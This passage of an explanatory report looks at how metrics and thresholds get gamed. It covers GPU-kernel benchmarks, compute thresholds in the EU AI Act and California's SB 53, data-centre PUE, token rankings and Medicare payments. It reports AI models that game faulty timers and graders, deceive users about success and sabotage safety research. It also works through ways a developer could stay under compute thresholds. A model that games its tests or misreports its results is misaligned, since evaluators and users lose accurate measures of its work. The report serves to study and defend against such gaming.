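The evidence that length limits make the text unreadable is also weak. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained models under several kinds of pressure, including length budgets. Some models solved math problems accurately while writing nonsensical reasoning, but this happened especially when the developers had set them to choose words more randomly.

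### Heating and cooling

Controlling a building means balancing energy use against comfort. The designer can subtract discomfort from the reward or set a limit on it. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this choice.

*Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) used a simulated building in which the reward always penalized electricity use, but penalized discomfort only when people were present and a standard formula predicted that more than 20% of them would be dissatisfied. At 20% there was no discomfort penalty, but at 21% the penalty covered the full 21%, so the threshold was a notch. The agent therefore had a reason to save energy until predicted dissatisfaction reached 20%, and no reason to make people more comfortable than that. This is a real saving if the owner considers 20% acceptable. But the formula estimates discomfort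 from conditions in the room, so if the occupants are unusually sensitive, more of them could be dissatisfied than it predicts.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how reinforcement learning controlled the chiller plants of two commercial buildings, following earlier work on cooling Google's data centers. The system was rewarded for using less energy, and separate constraints protected comfort and safety.

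An agent in this position could, in principle, shift energy use to equipment that its reward does not count. A chiller needs less electricity if it sends out warmer water, but fans elsewhere in the building may then have to run harder to keep rooms cool. If the reward counted only the chiller plant's electricity, the agent would appear to save energy even when the whole building used more.

Reports of such a fault in an occupied building are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because few of these agents have been used outside simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11% of the studies had applied their agent to a real building. It also describes an agent that, in simulation, controlled temperature as well as an ideal conventional controller but used 29% more energy. Poor performance of that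 kind is a more ordinary risk than gaming, and a whole-building electricity meter would reveal it.

### A faulty test or a trained habit

Fixing a faulty measurement may not undo all of its effects. Sakana AI's system used an evolutionary search, in which a language model writes many programs and the best-scoring ones serve as examples for the next round. This kind of search normally leaves the model unchanged, so if the developer repairs the test and discards the programs that exploited the fault, the model is no more likely to cheat than before.

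Each time a CUDA-L1 program scored highly because of the faulty timer, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write similar programs. A model trained this way could keep looking for faults after its developers had repaired the timer. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions.

Rogero summarizes evidence that the habit can grow and spread to other behavior. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that when o3 believed it could not satisfy both its human users and the automatic grader, it strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training went on. Anthropic found that a model which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. These experiments did not involve resource penalties,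 so they do not show that penalizing token use would have the same effect, and a model that merges paragraphs to lower a measured count may have learned only a style of writing.

How often models cheat also depends on how many tests can be gamed. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Given only the task description, frontier models could game 323 of them (16%). A model that cheated whenever it could might therefore cheat on only a sixth of the tasks, but its measured rate would be near 100% in an evaluation built from the gameable ones.

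Reported rates for the models of 2026 range just as widely. Rogero's survey reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to game about 80% of its runs on an early version of one programming benchmark. Cursor, which makes programming software, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce examined records of ordinary programming sessions and classified nearly 2% as severe cases of misleading users about success or weakening oversight. *EvilGenie* (2025) found explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the behavior is not confined to one developer.

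Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they cheated less. The cheating does seem to get more sophisticated as models become more capable, which makes low counts harder to trust.

None of these figures is a rate for resource use. For running time, the best available count is still the 82 programs out of 250 in CUDA-L1, which a model produced in training before anyone had fixed the timer. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies GPU code and other programs that models improve over many rounds. It scores thousands of runs twice, once on the tests that the agent can use and once on realistic tasks that it never sees. If a program's measured speed-up is 10 times on the first set and 2 times on the second, most of the apparent gain is false, even if nobody has found the trick.

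## What happens when AI rules and budgets depend on measured computing use?

An AI developer's legal duties can depend on how much computing it used to train a model. More training generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or it acts against its developer's wishes. The measured use is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and the real harm is the damage the model might do. Crossing the threshold brings new duties instead of a larger bill, but the threshold is still a notch because one more operation can bring all of those duties at once.

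### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk". The company offering it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

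The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the figure without a new law.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations must still publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents.

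The revenue threshold also creates a small incentive to delay sales. A developer with $495 million of revenue by mid-December could push some sales into January, much as the salespeople Oyer studied moved theirs between years. Splitting into two companies would not keep it under the threshold, because the law adds together the revenue of companies under common control.

### A model just under 10²⁵

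The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what developers should count. For many large language models, a simple estimate is enough:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 45 × 10²⁴ operations, far above the threshold of 10 × 10²⁴. The company keeps the model for its own use and generates 2 trillion tokens with it. It then trains a smaller model, with 100 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens that include those 2 trillion. Researchers call this distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one.

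| Step | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Counts toward the small model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 45 | No |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens | 2 | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Training the small model | 7.2 | Yes |

The second row assumes that generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of the number needed to train on one. The company used 54.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total but counts only 9.2 × 10²⁴, which puts the small model 8% under the threshold. If the company published the generated text, the count would fall to 7.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission leaves out public text because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other text that anyone can download.

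The company still couldn't be sure of avoiding the duties. The guidelines treat whatever a company develops from a large training run as the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. So the Commission might argue that the small model is a version of the large one. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

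Other ways of lowering the count don't work. Less precise arithmetic uses fewer computing resources, but every operation counts equally under the guidelines. A company must also count the computing used to generate text that it later discards, so if it keeps the best 10 of 100 samples, it must count the computing for all 100.

Estimation leaves more room for gaming. A company can estimate its computing use by multiplying its number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the average percentage of that speed they achieved. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for 25 days at an average of 45% of their top speed, the total is about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but at 50% it is about 10.7 × 10²⁴. Under the guidelines, an estimate need only be accurate to within 30% in the company's best judgement. A company unsure which percentage is right has a reason to choose the lower one, and an outsider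 would struggle to prove bad faith.

The rules for modified models are even looser. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If training the original took 60 × 10²⁴ operations, the second company could use up to 20 × 10²⁴, twice the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on those duties.

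The law also sets a threshold by release date. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, which gives them a reason to present a new model as an update of an old one. But the computing used for each update adds to the model's total, so repeated updates could push an old model over 10²⁵.

### Less computing without less risk

Much of the gap between training compute and risk arises for reasons unrelated to the law. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computing, a model that would have needed 16 × 10²⁴ operations needs only 8 × 10²⁴. It then falls below the threshold but is as dangerous as before. Many developers would also use distillation even without a threshold, because the small models it produces are cheaper to run.

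Models can also improve after training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission, reports that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened, partly because reasoning models do more of their computing when they are used. The small model in the example uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁶, about two billionths of what the training threshold allows. That extra computing doesn't count as training, but it might let the model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

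The definition of gaming used for factories and households is too broad for AI training, because it might cover all of this, and developers would want cheaper methods even without a threshold. A better test is whether a developer would have made the same choice if the threshold had been somewhere else. By this test, a company that distils all its models to save money is not gaming the threshold, but one that ends a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations when another week would have been worth the cost is gaming it. Both choices leave the regulator with the same problem, that a model below the threshold may be as risky as one above it.

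It is unclear whether any developer has stayed under a threshold on purpose. There are too few large AI models to test for bunching as economists do with tax returns, and developers disclose little. Erben and colleagues note that among companies with recent reasoning models, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Even if several models were found at 9 × 10²⁴, their developers might simply have had similar budgets. Internal records of a company cutting a training run short to avoid the duties would be much better evidence.

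The temptation is probably weakest for the leading developers' largest models. H100 chips running at half their top speed need about 5.6 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million, a small sum for a company competing at the frontier. Such a company would lose far more by holding back its best model than by complying with the duties. The threshold matters more to smaller companies, and to large companies deciding how to build their cheaper models.

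### The case for a first filter

Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds as the best measure available before a model's release. A developer can estimate a model's computing use before training starts, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips may be able to check it. Because computing is expensive, a threshold also tends to spare small firms. They recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and don't claim that it marks a fixed level of danger.

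This is a reasonable use for an imperfect measure, since closer examination can correct some of its mistakes. In the EU, a company whose model passes 10²⁵ can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The company must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage.

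The Commission can correct the opposite mistake by designating models below the threshold, which makes staying under it less valuable. If the duties would cost a company €5 million and it expects a 40% chance of designation, staying under saves it €3 million on average. But the chance of designation depends on whether the Commission has enough staff to notice the model. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models wanted a dramatic increase in staff at the EU's AI Office.

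A threshold meant to catch only the top 10 to 20 models also has to rise as developers use more computing, and the EU's has not. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but set aside work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months.

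If the threshold were raised to 10²⁶, the filter would catch fewer ordinary models, but the company in the example could use ten times as much computing on its small model and still stay under the threshold.

Critics have therefore proposed alternatives to compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) discusses qualitative criteria and rules that focus on the developer instead of the model. Under developer-focused rules, a company would not escape coverage by distilling a large model into a small one. California's revenue threshold partly takes this approach, but it applies only to companies that have also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

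Other studies in the collection that includes Erben and colleagues' work examine capability tests and a model's market reach. Tests relate more directly to harm than a count of operations does. But they can only be run once a model is trained, and a developer trying to avoid the duties could train its model to do badly on them. A threshold based on reach would miss a dangerous model with few users.

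California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, even if another measure would track risk better.

### Power usage effectiveness

Some rules for data centres limit a ratio instead of a total. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so it can't be lower than 1. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling, power conversion and lighting add 25% to what the computers use.

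Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 or less within two years of opening. Older ones have to reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030.

Because PUE is a ratio, a data centre can improve it by raising the bottom number as well as by lowering the top one. Suppose the computing equipment in a new data centre uses 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Everything else uses 1.5 GWh, plus another 0.1 GWh for each GWh of computing. The operator could make several changes:

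| Change | Computing (GWh) | Everything else (GWh) | Total (GWh) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Better cooling | 10 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 1.20 |
| Counting some cooling as computing | 10.5 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 1.19 |
| Less efficient servers | 15 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 1.20 |
| More efficient servers | 8 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.29 |

Better cooling saves 0.5 GWh and brings the data centre within the limit of 1.2. Reclassifying 0.5 GWh of cooling as computing gives a slightly better ratio but saves no energy. An operator can do this without false reporting by moving some of the cooling from the building's fans to fans inside the servers, because server fans usually count as computing equipment and other fans don't.

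The results in the last two rows are stranger. Servers that use 50% more energy for the same work bring the data centre within the limit, even though its total use rises by 5.5 GWh. Efficient servers save 2.2 GWh, more than four times as much as better cooling does, but they take the data centre further over the limit.

Few operators would waste electricity just to improve the ratio, because the additional 5.5 GWh would cost €825,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator close to the limit is more likely to put off replacing old servers or leave idle ones switched on. Reclassification is a more tempting way to game the limit because it costs much less.

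PUE is still useful for comparing two cooling systems that serve the same computers, because then only the overhead changes. It can't show whether the computers are efficient or whether their work is worth doing.

### Scoring the people who use the computers

Organisations can also measure how individual staff use computing. MacDonald, McCaig and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring and Gamification to Encourage Sustainable Use of Compute Clusters*, designed a score from 0 to 100 for researchers who share a group of computers at the University of Glasgow. It combines three parts, each running from 0 to 1:

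score = 100 × (0.4 × utilisation + 0.4 × hardware bonus + 0.2 × timing)

Utilisation is the share of the reserved processors and memory that a job uses. The hardware bonus rewards people for choosing types of chip that others leave idle, and the timing part rewards them for running jobs when electricity is relatively low in carbon.

Suppose a researcher reserves twice as much of everything as a job needs, so utilisation is 0.5. The job runs on a type of chip that is busy 90% of the time, while the least popular type is busy 40%. The bonus is the idle share of the chosen type divided by the idle share of the least popular one, or 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.17. With average timing (0.5), the score is about 37.

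The researcher could reserve only what the job needs, which would raise the score to 57 and free the rest for colleagues. Running a pointless program in the unused half would also raise it to 57 but use more electricity. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that people could game utilisation this way, but they assume good faith.

The score does not include total energy, so a researcher who runs the same unnecessary job ten times under the same conditions gets the same score as one who runs it once. MacDonald and colleagues recognise that the greenest choice is not to run useless work, but they point out that research depends on trial and error, so it's hard to say beforehand which work is useless. Penalising failed jobs is similarly difficult, because a job may fail through the user's mistake or a hardware fault.

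They planned to test the score for 12 weeks with about 35 researchers. Each person would spend three weeks with plain figures for energy and carbon, three with the score, three with a picture of a forest that looks healthier as the score improves, and three with the usual display. The trial had not begun when they described it, so there is no evidence yet that the score changes behaviour. With so few people, the trial will probably show more about how researchers understand the score than about how much energy it saves. No money depends on the score, so even if the researchers use it in good faith, people might behave differently if their pay or computer time were at stake.

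### Rewarding high token use

Some employers have instead treated high computing use as a sign of good work. In 2026 several companies ranked employees by how many AI tokens they used, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Supporters think that heavy users get more out of AI and that employees with low counts are neglecting it. Sigrid Jin, a developer who said he had used 50 billion tokens in a year, advised people to spend as much on AI as on rent.

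Fifty billion tokens a year is about 137 million a day, far more than anyone could read. AI agents working on their own must account for most of that, so the total is little guide to what the person achieved. An employee who wants to climb the ranking can run several agents on the same task, write needlessly long prompts or automate unnecessary jobs. If one agent would finish a task with 2 million tokens, running four uses about 8 million to produce one result.

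This resembles the case of the insurers that earn more when their members fill more prescriptions. Once employers ranked people by token count, the count probably became a worse guide to who was trying the new tools, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The employer pays for every token, so employees who inflate their count raise its costs, whereas an employee who games a low-use target may at least save it some money.

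By late May 2026, the press had reported that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were pulling back because of the cost. The obvious alternative is a token budget, which reverses the incentive. Unlike the budgets that developers put into training rewards, it applies to a person who can also choose which model to use.

A budget set in tokens can fail to control spending because models have different prices. Suppose an engineer may use 20 million tokens a month, and the company pays $2 per million for a small model and $20 per million for a large one. The engineer's monthly usage could cost $40 or $400, and the engineer has no reason to choose the cheaper model. A budget in dollars would fix this, but an engineer who reached it could still put off work until next month or paste the company's code into a personal AI account. Using a personal account would lower the measured cost but create a security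 risk that the budget doesn't count.

Public arguments about both practices rest mostly on anecdotes. A company could learn more by randomly assigning teams to have a ranking, a budget or neither, then comparing the work they finished as well as the tokens they used.

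## Which designs reduce gaming, and what does each cost?

A company that replaces its ranking of heavy AI users with a token budget stops employees from padding their counts, but gives them a reason to move work to personal accounts. Most changes to a threshold scheme have side effects like this. The table lists nine common changes.

| Design | Gaming it mainly stops | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
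| Measure something closer to the harm | Lowering the reading but not the harm | Dearer measurement |
| Longer or more numerous windows | Switching off for a few hours | Less incentive in the hours that matter most |
| Minimum charge on reserved capacity | Paying nothing for capacity that stands ready | Less reason to help at the peak |
| Sliding scale instead of a jump | Small false cuts near the threshold | Small rewards become too thin to notice |
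| Uncertain threshold or window | Aiming exactly at the cut-off | Wasted cuts and uneven treatment |
| Baseline that users cannot influence | Inflated baselines | Old data go stale |
| Random audits with penalties | False readings | Inspections and wrongful penalties |
| Weaker reward | Tricks that cost a fixed sum | Fewer real cuts |
| Second measure | Gaming that worsens the second reading | Gaming moves to what neither reading covers |

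### Measuring something closer to the harm

A better measure usually narrows the gap between measured use and harm without closing it. For example, Medicare used to pay hospices, which care for dying patients, essentially the same rate for every day of care, although a patient's first and last few days cost much more than the days between. Long stays were therefore more profitable. Weisbrod cites average stays of 271 days for dementia patients and 81 for cancer patients, so hospices had a reason to look for patients with dementia.

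Medicare later moved to two daily rates, $187.54 for the first 60 days and $145.14 after that. An 81-day stay brings in about $14,300, 6% less than if the higher rate applied throughout. A 271-day stay brings in about $41,900, or 18% less. Payments now follow costs more closely, but a longer stay is still more profitable if a day in the middle costs the hospice less than $145.14.

Designers also have to decide which harm the meter reading should track. If Texas charged large users for the power they draw when net load peaks, the reading would track shortages more closely but might track transmission costs less closely.

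### Longer windows and minimum charges

Measuring use over more hours reduces how much a customer saves by cutting use in any one of them. The four intervals in Texas add up to one hour, so using one megawatt-hour less during them saves $68,550. If the same charge depended on average use over 100 hours, that reduction would save about $686. Over 1,000 hours, it would save about $69.

If users know the hours in advance, a factory that loses $500 for each megawatt-hour it forgoes would avoid a window of up to about 137 hours, while a bitcoin mine that loses $100 would avoid one of up to about 686 hours. As the window gets longer, the factory therefore stops avoiding the charge before the mine does. The mine can keep avoiding it, but has to stay off for much longer, so it is more likely to be off when the grid needs it to be.

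If the window covered the whole year, avoiding a megawatt-hour would save less than $8, and the charge would give almost no reason to use less at the peak. The twelve-peak proposal in Texas would lengthen the window modestly, but it has no results yet.

Longer windows also mean fewer households pass by luck. In the earlier example, 16% of households met a 20% target by chance when the scheme compared one year with the year before. If it compared a four-year average with the average of the previous four years, chance variation would halve and about 2% would pass by luck. But households would have to wait four years for the reward.

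A minimum charge on reserved capacity stops users from avoiding the whole bill, but gives them a reason to reserve too little. If half of a Texas site's charge depended on its reserved capacity, reserving 10 MW less than it needed would save it about $343,000 a year. A site that needed the extra 10 MW for only a few hours would do this unless exceeding its reservation cost more than it saved, or the grid company could physically limit what it drew.

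### Sliding scales

Suppose the $50 discount for using no more than 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) shrank steadily to nothing between 900 and 1,000 kWh. A household at 910 kWh that hid 10 kWh would gain $5 instead of $50, so a trick costing $30 would no longer be worthwhile. But a household at 990 kWh that could hide 90 kWh would still gain $45. The scheme would also cost more, because households between 900 and 1,000 kWh would receive part of the discount without changing their usage. Paying a flat rate for every unit saved removes the threshold but requires a baseline for each user.

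A single cut-off may be worth keeping when rewards are small. In *Analysis of Medicare Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, Bastani, Bayati and colleagues modelled providers that choose treatments while knowing more about each patient than Medicare does. They considered bonuses and penalties of at most 1 to 3% of Medicare's ordinary payments. In their model, a single cut-off always works better than a sliding scale when the reward is small, because a sliding scale dilutes the reward further.

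Simulations with different assumptions supported this result. But Bastani and colleagues did not directly model providers avoiding sicker patients, which doctors in New Jersey seem to have done. Their result is therefore better evidence about how to motivate providers than about how to stop gaming.

### Uncertain thresholds and windows

A utility could draw the threshold at random between 800 and 1,000 kWh and announce it after the month ends. Each kilowatt-hour saved within that range would raise a household's chance of the $50 discount by half a percentage point, worth 25 cents. On average, this pays the same as a sliding scale of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour over the same range. A household that hid 10 kWh would gain only $2.50 on average. But a household that used 890 kWh in both June and July might get $50 for one month and nothing for the other, which many people would consider unfair.

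Users give up more electricity when the window is uncertain. In the earlier example, the 100 MW site in Texas had to forgo 30 times as much electricity because it didn't know the four intervals in advance. Some of the extra cuts may help the grid on other hot days, but the rest only reduce output. The uncertainty also favours companies that can buy good forecasts. Publishing the chance of a peak, as Zhang and colleagues suggested, would reduce that advantage but make the peak easier to avoid.

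Vuelvas and colleagues' contract uses random calls to limit exaggerated baselines, though only theory and simulation support this design. Such uncertainty is harder to build into legal duties, because a company needs to know whether a law applies to it.

### Baselines that users cannot influence

Users cannot inflate a baseline based on readings taken before anyone knew about the reward. Weather can still make it wrong, but a utility can correct for this using data from similar households outside the scheme.

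Suppose a household used 1,000 kWh last June, and similar households outside the scheme have used 10% less this June because it was cooler. The household's baseline becomes 900 kWh. If it uses 800 kWh this June, it has saved about 11% and misses a 20% target, which it would have met if its use were compared only with its own use last June.

This removes the effect of luck that all households share, such as the weather, but not luck that affects only one household, such as a holiday. The utility has to keep some households out of the scheme, and the old readings become less reliable as families grow or move.

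Using only the outside households' average would avoid stale data. But if that average were 900 kWh, a household that always used 700 kWh could collect a reward every month without changing its use. Such households would have the most reason to join.

### Random audits

Weisbrod reports that staff at US veterans' hospitals took advantage of weak outside monitoring to understate how long patients waited for appointments. Auditing a random sample of readings can deter false ones.

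Suppose a household can spend $10 on tampering with its meter to collect the $50 discount. The utility inspects 5% of the winners, and anyone it catches loses the discount and pays a fine. The fine must be more than $750 to make tampering unprofitable. If the utility inspects 20%, a fine just over $150 is enough. But if each inspection costs $100 and there are 1,000 winners, the cost of inspections rises from $5,000 to $20,000. Larger fines let the utility spend less on inspections, but they do more harm to a household that the inspector wrongly accuses.

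Audits may not increase the real reduction. The following figures are the author's own calculation, extending the earlier model. In that model, an agent R units above the threshold earns 10 for reaching it. A real cut of a costs 2a², and a false cut of g costs g²/2. Suppose the risk of a penalty raises the cost of a false cut to 2g². Real and false cuts then cost the same, so the cheapest mix is half of each:

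a = g = R/2

The total cost is 2(R/2)² + 2(R/2)² = R². This reaches 10 when R is about 3.16, so agents farther away than that do nothing. With agents spread evenly above the threshold, the totals are:

| | Without audits | With audits |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest agent to take part | 5 | 3.16 |
| Real share | one fifth | one half |
| Measured cut | 12.5 | 5 |
| Real cut | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payout | 50 | about 32 |
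| Agents' own costs, including expected penalties | about 16.7 | about 10.5 |

Each agent that still takes part makes 2.5 times the real cut it made before. But agents between 3.16 and 5 units from the threshold drop out, and they had been making some real cuts along with the false ones.

These effects cancel exactly. If the real share is s, reaching the threshold costs an agent 2sR², so agents take part up to a distance of √(5/s). Their real cuts add up to s × (5/s) ÷ 2 = 2.5, whatever the value of s.

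The exact cancellation requires agents to be evenly spread and costs to rise with the square of the cut. If all agents started within 2 units of the threshold, nobody would drop out and audits would raise the real cut from 0.4 to 1. If they all started between 3 and 5 units away, most would drop out and audits would lower the real cut from 1.6 to about 0.25. Audits therefore work best when most agents are already close to the threshold.

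Even if the real cut stays the same, the scheme saves money as long as the audits cost less than the 18 they save in rewards. Alternatively, raising the reward to about 13.6 would bring the payout back to 50 and increase the real cut to about 3.4.

Audits do not reduce lawful displacement. An inspector visiting an Ontario factory that shuts down for five hours a year would find an accurate meter and nothing to penalise.

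### Weaker rewards

In the model without audits, lowering the reward from 10 to 5 would halve the real reduction to 1.25 and cut the payout from 50 to about 18. Each unit of real reduction would cost about 14 instead of 20, but four fifths of the measured reduction would still be false.

Reducing the reward works better against a trick that costs a fixed sum. In Ontario, the saving from running a gas-fired generator in peak hours would have had to fall by about four fifths before the cheapest generators stopped being worthwhile. A reduction that large would also have removed most of the incentive for factories to make real cuts in their electricity use at the peak.

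Hospices provide some evidence that weaker incentives reduce gaming. Medicare pays for-profit and nonprofit hospices the same rates, but nonprofits cannot distribute their earnings to the people who control them. Weisbrod describes his earlier study with Richard Lindrooth, which covered 106,698 admissions to 638 urban hospices in 1993. For-profit hospices admitted a larger share of patients whose age, diagnosis and recent treatment suggested a long stay. This may be because nonprofit managers had less to gain from profitable patients, but they may also have cared less about profit in the first place.

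### A second measure

Charlottesville could have charged 40 cents a bag plus 2 cents a pound for garbage. An ordinary 20-pound bag would still have cost 80 cents, but squeezing ten bags into seven would have saved $1.20 instead of $2.40. Someone who dumped a bag by the roadside would still have saved 80 cents, because dumping reduces both the bag count and the weight. The city could not easily charge for roadside litter without knowing who had left it.

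Weisbrod recommends combining several measures with weak rewards. The recommendation comes from case studies, not from a test of such a scheme. Each extra measure costs money to collect, and designers must decide how much it should count. If a hospital can earn the same bonus by saving $100 or by raising its patient satisfaction score by one point, it will probably choose whichever is easier.

### Protecting the measurement from an AI system

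AI developers can apply several of these designs at once because they control the test and can repeat it thousands of times. Most of the tests discussed here again involve GPU kernels. Keeping the measurement out of the model's reach is a natural place to start, given the faulty timer in Li and colleagues' first training run.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) is a set of 235 kernel tasks with unusually thorough protection against gaming. Each program runs in a separate process. Before every timed run, the evaluator copies the input to a new place in memory, which makes it harder for the program to recognise the input and reuse an old answer. The evaluator also checks whether the program has replaced the timing functions.

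These checks, together with a language model that reviewed the code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 259 used less precise arithmetic than the task required, another 134 altered functions such as the timer, and 100 hid work from the timer. The counts exclude any gaming that the checks missed.

The evaluator also estimates the shortest time in which the chip could do the job:

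shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

Suppose a task needs 10¹² operations and moves 10 gigabytes of data, on a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and move 8,000 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 1 millisecond, and moving the data takes at least 1.25 milliseconds. If a program appears to finish in 0.1 milliseconds, something is probably wrong, though it may not be gaming. The estimate ignores legitimate shortcuts that depend on the particular numbers in the data.

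Distance from this limit also measures progress better than speed-up over a reference program, which depends on how slow the reference was. In *SOL-ExecBench*, speed-up was almost uncorrelated with how close a program came to the physical limit (r = 0.10). A program could be 10 times as fast as the reference and still take more than 10 times the shortest possible time.

To stop programs from hiding work, the evaluator bans them from using several work queues at once. This also restricts honest programmers, because several queues can be a legitimate way to save time. Some programs may therefore be unable to match the baseline they are scored against.

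### Correct results before credit for speed

A fast program that gives wrong answers saves nothing, so several developers reward speed only after the answers pass a test. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct program 1 point plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth curve that flattens as speed increases. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 points to a program that builds, another 1 if it is correct, and up to 1.5 for speed.

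The next table shows the share of the maximum reward that different programs would earn under these formulas. It leaves out a term that Liu and colleagues added later.

| Program | Liu and colleagues | Tehrani and colleagues | *AMDKernelVault* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds but gives wrong answers | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Correct, as fast as the reference | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| Correct, 2 times as fast | 75% | 77% | 61% |
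| Correct, 4 times as fast | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Correct, 100 times as fast | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the reward equaled the speed-up, a program that made the timer falsely show a 100-times speed-up would get 25 times the reward of one that was really 4 times as fast. Under these three formulas, the two would get about the same reward. The cap would also remove the extra reward for a real improvement from 4 times to 100 times, but Liu and colleagues found that models rarely achieved more than 3 times.

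Averages also need protection from gaming, and using the geometric mean reduces the effect of a single false result. If three programs run at the reference speed and a fourth falsely appears 100 times as fast, the ordinary average of the four speed-ups is about 26, while the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is about 3.2. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported geometric means in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* and disqualified any program that broke their rules against gaming.

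Rewarding correctness more than speed can leave models with little incentive to produce fast programs. Under Tehrani and colleagues' formula, a correct program earns about 31% of the maximum reward however slow it is. On their company's own test, training raised the share of correct programs from 43.7% to 77.0%, but average speed rose only from 0.73 to 0.81 times that of a standard compiler. They attributed the small gain in speed partly to the weak reward for it and partly to the model solving harder problems, where large speed-ups were less likely.

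A strict correctness test can encourage gaming when the task is too hard. If a model makes 16 attempts, of which 15 are honest failures that earn nothing and one is a trick that passes the test, training reinforces only the trick. *Kevin* saw frequent gaming of this kind with a small model and switched to a more capable one. Another way to reward honest attempts is to give partial credit for programs that build successfully, but this also rewards code that doesn't work.

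### Measuring the saving a second way

Liu and colleagues checked whether the new code in a program ran, and treated the program as incorrect if it did not. Without this check, results stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

Models could still pass the check by rewriting something trivial. In one case, the new code accounted for only 0.014% of the program's running time on the chip, so making it faster could save almost no time. Code from an earlier model, AutoTriton, was faster than the reference on 30.6% of medium-level tasks but at least 1.2 times as fast on only 9.2%.

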